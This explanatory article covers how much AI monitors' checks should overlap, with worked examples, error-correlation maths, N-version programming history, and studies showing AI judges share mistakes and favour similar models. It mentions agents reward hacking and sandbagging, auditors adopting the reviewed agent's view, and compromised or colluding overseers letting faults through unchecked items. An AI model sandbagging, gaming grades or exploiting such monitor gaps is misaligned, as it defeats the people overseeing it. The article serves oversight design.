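# How much should AI monitors' oversight responsibilities overlap?

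## What does it mean for overseers' responsibilities to overlap?

An overseer is a person, an AI model or a fixed program that checks what an AI system has produced or done. One AI system often has several overseers, such as a suite of automated tests, a second model that reads the first model's work, and a staff member who deals with whatever looks wrong. Two overseers' responsibilities overlap to the extent that they check the same things. Overlap can range from none, where each overseer checks work that no other overseer checks, to complete, where every overseer checks all the work.

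### Why AI work has several checkers

People alone cannot keep up with AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons: an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced the first problem when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, at most a word or so). METR's small team handed much of the reading to other AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on them, and warned that they may have made errors that nobody caught. One of these models often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

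The expertise problem is harder to solve by spending more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice.

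Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI work that they could not check unaided. In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that often got such questions wrong. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Each of the two tasks had only four participants, so the results illustrate the approach but don't reliably measure its benefit. There are more elaborate protocols, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

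Companies do use simpler monitoring, in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for the company's internal traffic: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows.

### Judges, items and errors

Many of these overseers are AI judges, which are language models instructed to give a verdict or a score on another model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual forms. The judge receives the original request, one or more responses and a list of criteria, and returns a score (say, from 1 to 10), a choice between two responses, or a rating against a supplied reference answer. Setting a passing mark turns a score into a verdict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*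 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI oversight" for two jobs that such models now do, scoring outputs and labelling training data for other models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also includes monitoring systems already in use, and calls one model's check on another a default instrument of oversight.

An *item* is one output, action or piece of work to be checked, such as a change an AI agent writes to the program that runs an online shop. A *requirement* is one thing the item must satisfy. For example, the change must calculate sales tax correctly, leave old orders as they were, and not write customers' card numbers into a log file. A large item may have hundreds of requirements.

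An overseer can *miss* a problem by passing a faulty item or an unmet requirement, or raise a *false alarm* by flagging a sound item or a met requirement. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The harder Hall and Thompson tried to make AI auditors catch every real problem in a set of agent transcripts, the more false alarms they had to sift through. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of the sound transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking (cheating on a graded task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding its true abilities).

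Overseers who judge the same item form a *panel*, which needs a *combination rule* to turn their verdicts into one decision. The panels in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept a piece of AI-written database code only if every judge accepts it, so a single flag stops it. A majority vote stops fewer sound items, but two overseers who missed a fault can outvote one who saw it.

### The assignment table

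An assignment specifies which overseer checks which item. The simplest way to record one is a table with a row for each overseer and a column for each item. In this example, there are three overseers, A, B and C, and twelve items, and each overseer has time for four checks.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | | |
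| **B** | × | × | | | × | × | | | | | | |
| **C** | | | × | × | × | × | | | | | | |

The number of crosses in a row is that overseer's workload, which is four for each overseer. The number of crosses in a column is the number of checks that item gets. Items 1 to 6 get two checks each, and the rest get none. The overlap between two overseers is the number of columns where both have a cross. A and B share items 1 and 2, A and C share 3 and 4, and B and C share 5 and 6.

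Overseers can share or divide the requirements within an item, as well as the items themselves. A and B may both be assigned the shop's program change, while A checks only the tax calculation and B only the card numbers. The table above would show two checks of that item, though each requirement was checked only once. To show this, the columns would have to stand for requirements within items, and a table that had looked full might then have only one cross in most columns.

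The third way responsibilities can overlap is in the evidence overseers read. Two overseers can check the same requirement of the same item using different evidence. To find out whether the change logs card numbers, one might read the agent's own account of what it did, and the other might run the program and open the log file. If both read only the agent's account, and the account is wrong, both will pass the change however carefully they read. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem at a larger scale. Ten research papers may each give evidence that a new model is not pursuing a hidden goal, and together they look like a strong case. If all ten rest on one assumption about how such models behave, the case is much weaker than it looks.

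So "two overseers checked it" can mean several things, and readers learn little from the phrase unless they know which items, requirements and evidence the two overseers had in common.

### What overlap is for

The classic argument for overlap, which many managers have treated as waste, comes from Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, in his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He begins with a flight he was on that made an emergency landing because of a rudder fault, which the pilot compensated for with other features of the aircraft. Landau observes that an airliner is a very redundant system and that its redundancy accounts for its reliability. He thought organisations could work the same way, with unreliable units forming a highly reliable whole. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*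 (2022) reproduces, he writes that the probability of failure falls exponentially as redundancy rises.

That arithmetic applies only when units fail independently, and the aeroplane story shows why. The pilot fell back on parts that could do some of the rudder's work and did not share its fault. An identical second rudder might have had the same defect. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) addresses a further difficulty, which is that agents in an organisation, unlike aeroplane parts, can choose how much effort to put in.

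The first purpose of overlap, then, is to catch what one overseer misses. If A passes a faulty item, B may stop it.

Overlap also makes it possible to measure how well the overseers perform. An organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, wrote Landau, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Managers of large image-labelling projects face this problem when they want to know which workers are accurate but don't know the right labels. The standard method starts from the majority label on each image and scores each worker against it. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out that when each image has only one label, every worker matches the majority on every image, so the method rates them all as perfect. The paper instead trains a model on all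 the labels and compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions. This works if each worker labels enough images, but the model's prediction is in effect a second label on every image, which restores some overlap.

Comparing overseers' verdicts won't reveal every mistake, which matters a good deal for AI judges. When two overseers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but Gorbett and colleagues stress that agreement alone doesn't show whether both are right or both made the same mistake.

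The remaining purpose is protection against an overseer who is careless or has been compromised, for example by bribery or hacking. If an item has only one overseer, its safety depends entirely on that overseer. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formalizes this idea, though its agents make decisions in turn rather than review finished work. It defines a decision process as having "k-oversight" if, whenever harm occurs, at least k different agents each had a strategy at some point that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In the paper's example, six factories discharge waste one after another into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and four loads in the same lake kill its fish. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can save the fish by putting one load into each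 lake, because the other can add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three. Since each agent could have prevented the harm alone, the process has two-oversight, and one rogue agent cannot kill the fish unless the other fails to prevent it. Protection against k colluding agents requires (k+1)-oversight. The paper also proves that if any way of dividing the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, it can be achieved with only k agents.

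### Twelve checks, three ways

The three overseers, with four checks each, can check all twelve items once, six items twice (as in the table), or four items three times.

Suppose three of the twelve items are faulty. Each overseer misses 20% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which is close to what Hall and Thompson found for the best auditors on sandbagging. A flag from any overseer stops an item. For now, assume the overseers' errors are independent.

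| Plan | Items nobody checks | Faults caught, on average, out of 3 | Chance that a fault in a checked item gets through | Chance that a sound checked item is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve items once | 0 | 2.4 | 20% | 5% |
| Six items twice | 6 | 1.4 | 4% | 10% |
| Four items three times | 8 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 14% |

If unchecked items go out anyway, the first plan catches by far the most faults, because a first check on a faulty item catches the fault four times in five, while a second check can only catch what the first one missed. But the plan gives no way to compare overseers, since no two of them check the same item. If one overseer is compromised, it also leaves four items with no working check, and an attacker who knew the assignment would put the faults in those items.

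The answer changes if unchecked items have to wait, because the relevant measure is then the share of released items that are faulty. The first plan releases roughly nine items, of which about 7% are faulty. The second releases about four, with 1.5% faulty, and the third releases between two and three, with 0.3% faulty. The lower fault rate would not justify the lost output for changes to a shop's product descriptions, but it might for changes to the code that handles card payments.

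If three overseers check six items twice, each pair has two items in common. Their disagreements start to show, though not which of them is wrong. If one overseer is compromised, another still checks each of the six items, but two compromised overseers acting together could let faults through in the two items they share. If the overseers instead check four items three times, one who keeps disagreeing with the other two stands out, though that one may be right, and a fault gets through only if all three miss or allow it. But this leaves eight items unchecked. If those are released unread, checking the other four does little to stop an attacker who knows which four they are.

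These figures assume that the overseers' errors are independent. If all three overseers miss exactly the same faults, the second and third checks catch nothing new. The number of faults caught then drops from 1.4 to 1.2 under the second plan and from 1.0 to 0.8 under the third, and the same items still go unchecked.

Overlap reduces coverage, because each second review of one item takes time that could have gone to an unreviewed one. It also helps little when overseers fail on the same items. AI judges may well do this, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

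## How much does an extra overseer add when errors are correlated?

Suppose an overseer misses a fraction p of faulty items, say 20%. If k overseers have the same miss rate and err independently, the chance that they all miss a given fault is pᵏ. This formula gave the 4% and 0.8% in the twelve-item example, and with five overseers it gives about 0.03%. This is the exponential fall that Landau described, and it holds only if the second overseer catches the faults the first one missed as often as it catches any others.

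### Two overseers

Error correlation, written r, measures how far two overseers depart from independence. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. To see its effect, score each overseer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here the product of the averages is p². The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). So, for two overseers with the same miss rate:

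chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.4, this gives 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104. The pair misses 10.4% of faults, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

Another way to picture r = 0.4 is that the second overseer repeats the first one's verdict on 40% of items and judges the other 60% independently. The pair then again misses 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4% of faults. Real overseers may not behave this way, but any two with the same individual miss rates and correlation would jointly miss the same share.

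The second overseer therefore catches an additional 9.6% of faulty items (the 20% that the first missed, minus the 10.4% that both missed). An independent second overseer would catch an additional 16%.

When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)). Gorbett and colleagues use it to show that choosing a less similar overseer can make the pair miss more faults. Suppose a manager replaces the second overseer with one that misses 35% of faults but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first overseer's. The pair now misses 10.8% of faults, slightly more than before, because the lower correlation doesn't make up for the lost accuracy.

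Two overseers' individual miss rates are compatible with a wide range of miss rates for the pair. The pair never misses more than its better member does alone, and it misses that many only if the weaker overseer shares all of the better one's misses. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, overseers with error rates of 10% and 5% both err on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, and on as many as 5% if they are not. Someone who knows only the individual rates could therefore misjudge the pair's rate by a factor of ten.

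### The effective number of overseers

For larger panels, statisticians usually ask how much the panel's average verdict would vary by chance. Let each overseer's error have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of the average error adds up k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², and divides the total by k². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the result as σ²(1/k + r(k − 1)/k). With n independent overseers, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of overseers:

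effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Kish formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Pollsters need it because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a hundred interviews on one street provide less information than a hundred spread across a country.

| Correlation r | 2 overseers | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 20.0 | none |
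| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

As k grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent overseers, a level that just three overseers reach at r = 0.1. A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

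The effective number of overseers applies to the average of their verdicts, so substituting it for k in pᵏ can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that every overseer misses the same fault.

### Majorities and vetoes

The usual argument for large panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. With voters who are each right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. When the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

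Both conditions matter, but independence is harder to meet. Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same error patterns as the nine real AI judges but voted independently. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real majority, which was barely better than the best single judge.

A majority vote is only one way to combine verdicts. The "any flag" rule from the twelve-item example is also called "all must approve". The "all must flag" rule stops an item only if every overseer objects. The table below compares the rules for three overseers who each miss 20% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound items. The correlated case uses the simple model from earlier, in which all three give the same verdict on 40% of items and judge the rest independently.

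| Rule | Misses, r = 0 | Misses, r = 0.4 | False alarms, r = 0 | False alarms, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Any flag (all must approve) | 0.8% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 14.2% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| All must flag | 48.8% | 37.3% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Correlation brings every rule closer to the performance of a single overseer. The "any flag" rule loses the most protection, with ten times as many misses as it would have if errors were independent, though it also raises fewer false alarms. Expanding its panel from three overseers to nine reduces misses only from 8.5% to 8.0%, because all nine still repeat one another on 40% of items, and it increases false alarms from 10.6% to 24%.

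The choice of rule depends on what happens when an item stops. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. A train can wait at a red signal, so the railway could safely stop trains on any disagreement. Some flight controls have no such safe state, but a majority vote at least keeps the system running.

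### Why overseers err together

Overseers can fail together without influencing one another, because some items are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed this effect in N-version programming, where separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the output.

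Eckhardt and Lee assign each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. For two programmers picked at random, the versions fail independently on any single input, so both fail on it with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero, and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent overall. In the notation above, r is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p).

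The paper illustrates this with a pair of coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

Overseers' errors can also be correlated because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 62% of faulty items have obvious faults that no overseer misses, while the other 38% have subtle faults that each overseer independently misses 52% of the time. Each overseer's overall miss rate is then about 20%, and the correlation between any two overseers' misses is about 0.4. Keeping the overseers apart would not lower this correlation.

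Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much this could matter for very reliable programs. They had little data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and the hardest inputs cause one version in ten to fail. A single version then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed distribution it takes seventeen versions.

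Adding versions can even make the majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all programmers would handle an input incorrectly, each version is more likely to be wrong than right on it, so by the Condorcet theorem, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of the paper's examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises when more are added.

The other reason for joint failure is a shared cause. Engineers call such events common-cause failures (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*). Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Two AI judges may likewise fail together because they learned from the same flawed training examples, or because both rely on an agent's false account of its own work.

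The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause and the rest to causes specific to that component. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the assumption that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails at once. Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 10%. The common cause then disables all the pumps about once in 10,000 demands, whereas two independent pumps would fail together only once in a million. Adding more pumps doesn't reduce the common-cause rate of one in 10,000, so the engineer has to remove the common cause or add something that it cannot affect.

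The assumption that every overseer fails at once is strong, because a misleading log may fool most of the overseers who read it but not all. The model therefore underestimates how well large panels perform, which makes it a cautious choice where a joint miss would be very harmful.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the early 1980s, no one knew whether separately written programs fail independently, but some engineers were already assuming they did. Advocates of N-version programming hoped it would allow less testing, because they thought two programs were unlikely to contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly.

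Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

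Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Programs written at different universities still failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them, so the Irvine program was no backup for the Virginia one.

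About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some were mistakes that any programmer might make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

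Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* later reported that a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a group of three on 0.004%. The group's failure rate was about seventeen times lower, but it would have been roughly 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They objected that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming done properly, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

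Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. A later experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, tested independence with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it.

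Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared faults, since no controlled experiment had compared the two processes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied and said it did not show that N-version programming was useless. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

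### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Accurate measurements of r for every pair of overseers do not determine how often the whole panel fails. Chen (2026) proves this with a small example in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Two panels of three overseers, A, B and C, each check four faulty items. The table lists which overseers miss each fault.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
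|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First panel** | nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| **Second panel** | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both panels, each overseer misses two of the four faults, and each pair misses exactly one fault in common. Two independent overseers who each miss half the faults would both miss one in four on average, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet under the "any flag" rule, the first panel catches every fault, while the second misses one of the four.

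The gap can be just as wide in larger panels with more realistic miss rates. Take nine overseers who each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair. The Kish formula gives an effective number of 2.1 whatever the reason for the correlation. The results depend heavily on the reason:

| Cause of the correlation | Misses under "any flag" | Misses under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
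| All nine give the same verdict on 40% of items | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| 38% of faults are subtle, and each overseer misses 52% of those | 0.1% | 21.1% |

If the faults are subtle, there is a good chance that at least one of nine overseers will notice, and under an "any flag" rule one is enough. A majority vote ignores a lone flag and does slightly worse than a single overseer. If the overseers repeat one another's judgments, often none of them flags the fault, so no voting rule can catch it. A manager who knew only the miss rate and the correlation could not tell which kind of panel they had.

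Chen found a similar problem in real models. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models and became steadily worse as Chen enlarged the group. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models were also solving problems rather than checking someone else's work.

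Counting joint failures directly is more reliable. For a panel of overseers, this means giving them all the same set of items with known faults and counting the faults that none of them flags. The set has to be fairly large. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong, but that result is still compatible with a true joint failure rate of nearly 3%.

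## How often do AI overseers make the same mistakes?

Some AI overseers answer a question they are given, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Others review a piece of work and list the faults they find. When two overseers answer the same question, anyone who knows the right answer can count how often both are wrong. Two reviewers listing faults may write about different parts of the work, so their shared errors are harder to count, and the second reviewer has more opportunity to add something new.

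### Nine judges on the same questions

Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each pair of sentences in the main dataset, the judges decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An earlier project had asked 100 people to label every pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as the right answer. The sample had 1,000 pairs, split equally among those on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed.

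Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the thousand items, but they were all wrong on 51. Because their errors overlapped, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Groups of five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 on average, so the last four added very little.

The results were similar on three other sets of 1,000 items: more sentence pairs, short stories for which the judge picks the more likely of two explanations, and pairs of chatbot answers from which the judge picks the better one.

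| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine correct | Best single judge correct | Majority correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (second dataset) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations of stories | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

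The panel's majority vote beat the best judge only on the main dataset, and by a margin that could easily be due to chance. But the average judge on that dataset was right only 67.5% of the time, and someone without the right answers can't tell which judge is best, so a panel protects them from picking a poor one. An organisation that can test its judges on items with known answers would do about as well, or better, using only the judge that scores highest.

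All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the main items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Agreement was therefore informative, but much less so than if the judges' errors had been independent, in which case only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Some of this correlation could come from items that are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To check, Kohli grouped the main items by how much people had disagreed about them and simulated independent judges within each group. With three groups, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, and with ten groups it explained 13.5%. However, this measures difficulty for people, and a sentence pair that people find easy may be hard for every language model. The resulting errors would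 add to the unexplained part of the gap.

The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or raised the setting that makes a model's output more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and made the majority less accurate. Using different developers' models helped only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60.

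Perhaps, then, a cleverer way of counting the votes could recover what the majority loses. Kohli tried three on the main dataset:

- The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without seeing any right answers. It scored 70.7%, worse than a plain majority.
- Giving more weight to judges who had been accurate on other items scored 72.2%.
- Giving less weight to judges whose errors repeated those of others scored 72.4%. The same method closed a fifth of the gap on chatbot answers but cut accuracy on the stories from 88.7% to 86.2%.

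Excluding that last, erratic method, no weighting closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the four tasks. Kohli concludes that the judges' votes don't contain the missing information. That is certainly true of the 51 items that every judge got wrong. But the majority was wrong on 280 items, so at least one judge was right on the other 229, and the weights could not identify which judge that was.

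Kohli also compared the judges with people by repeatedly drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each item. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies an error correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favours people in two ways. Kohli treated the majority human label as the right answer, so people as a group couldn't be wrong. Drawing labels at random also hides any habits or misunderstandings that two particular people might share, leaving only the correlation that arises because some items are harder than others.

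The AI judges' errors were sometimes debatable too. On the 51 items that all nine got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Still, ambiguity doesn't explain most of the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. AI judges probably repeat one another's errors more than people do, but "twice as independent" is too precise a claim for this evidence.

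### Hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions

Two judges who both get a yes-or-no question wrong have given the same answer. With more options, they can choose different wrong answers, and their disagreement warns that at least one of them is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

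When two models both missed a question on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random picking is a weak baseline because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that even unrelated models would choose. But tempting answers are unlikely to explain the most extreme pair. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has published any connection between the two.

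When two AI models were both wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In a statistical model fitted to the HELM results, two AI models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is 74%.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer was wrong. As a result, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, and to underrate more accurate ones.

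A hiring simulation in the same paper shows the effect of models judging applicants similarly. Twenty employers fill the same kind of job, and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If they ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not rely on the other nineteen employers for an independent judgment.

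### How similarity changes with capability

Comparing the similarity of strong and weak models requires some care, because accurate models agree more simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues start from a standard correction for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

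If those two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For equally accurate overseers giving yes-or-no verdicts, this similarity equals the error correlation r.

Their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), makes two changes. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a confident answer counts for more than a near tie. Observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products. This gives the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is calculated the same way for two hypothetical models that give the right option the real models' average probabilities and spread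 the rest evenly over the wrong options. With four options and an average of 0.8 on the right one for both models, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or 0.653. If observed agreement averages 0.74 over all questions, CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easy ones, so difficulty does not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is still unknown.

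Better overseers can let fewer faults through even as their mistakes become more similar. If each of two overseers misses a fraction p of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, the second catches (1 − p)(1 − r) of the faults the first missed. Suppose better models cut p from 30% to 10% while r rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of faults that both overseers miss falls from 15% to 6%, but the second overseer now catches only 36% of the first one's misses, down from 49%.

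Similarity also affects which work a judge approves. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, including models from other developers, and this remained true after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

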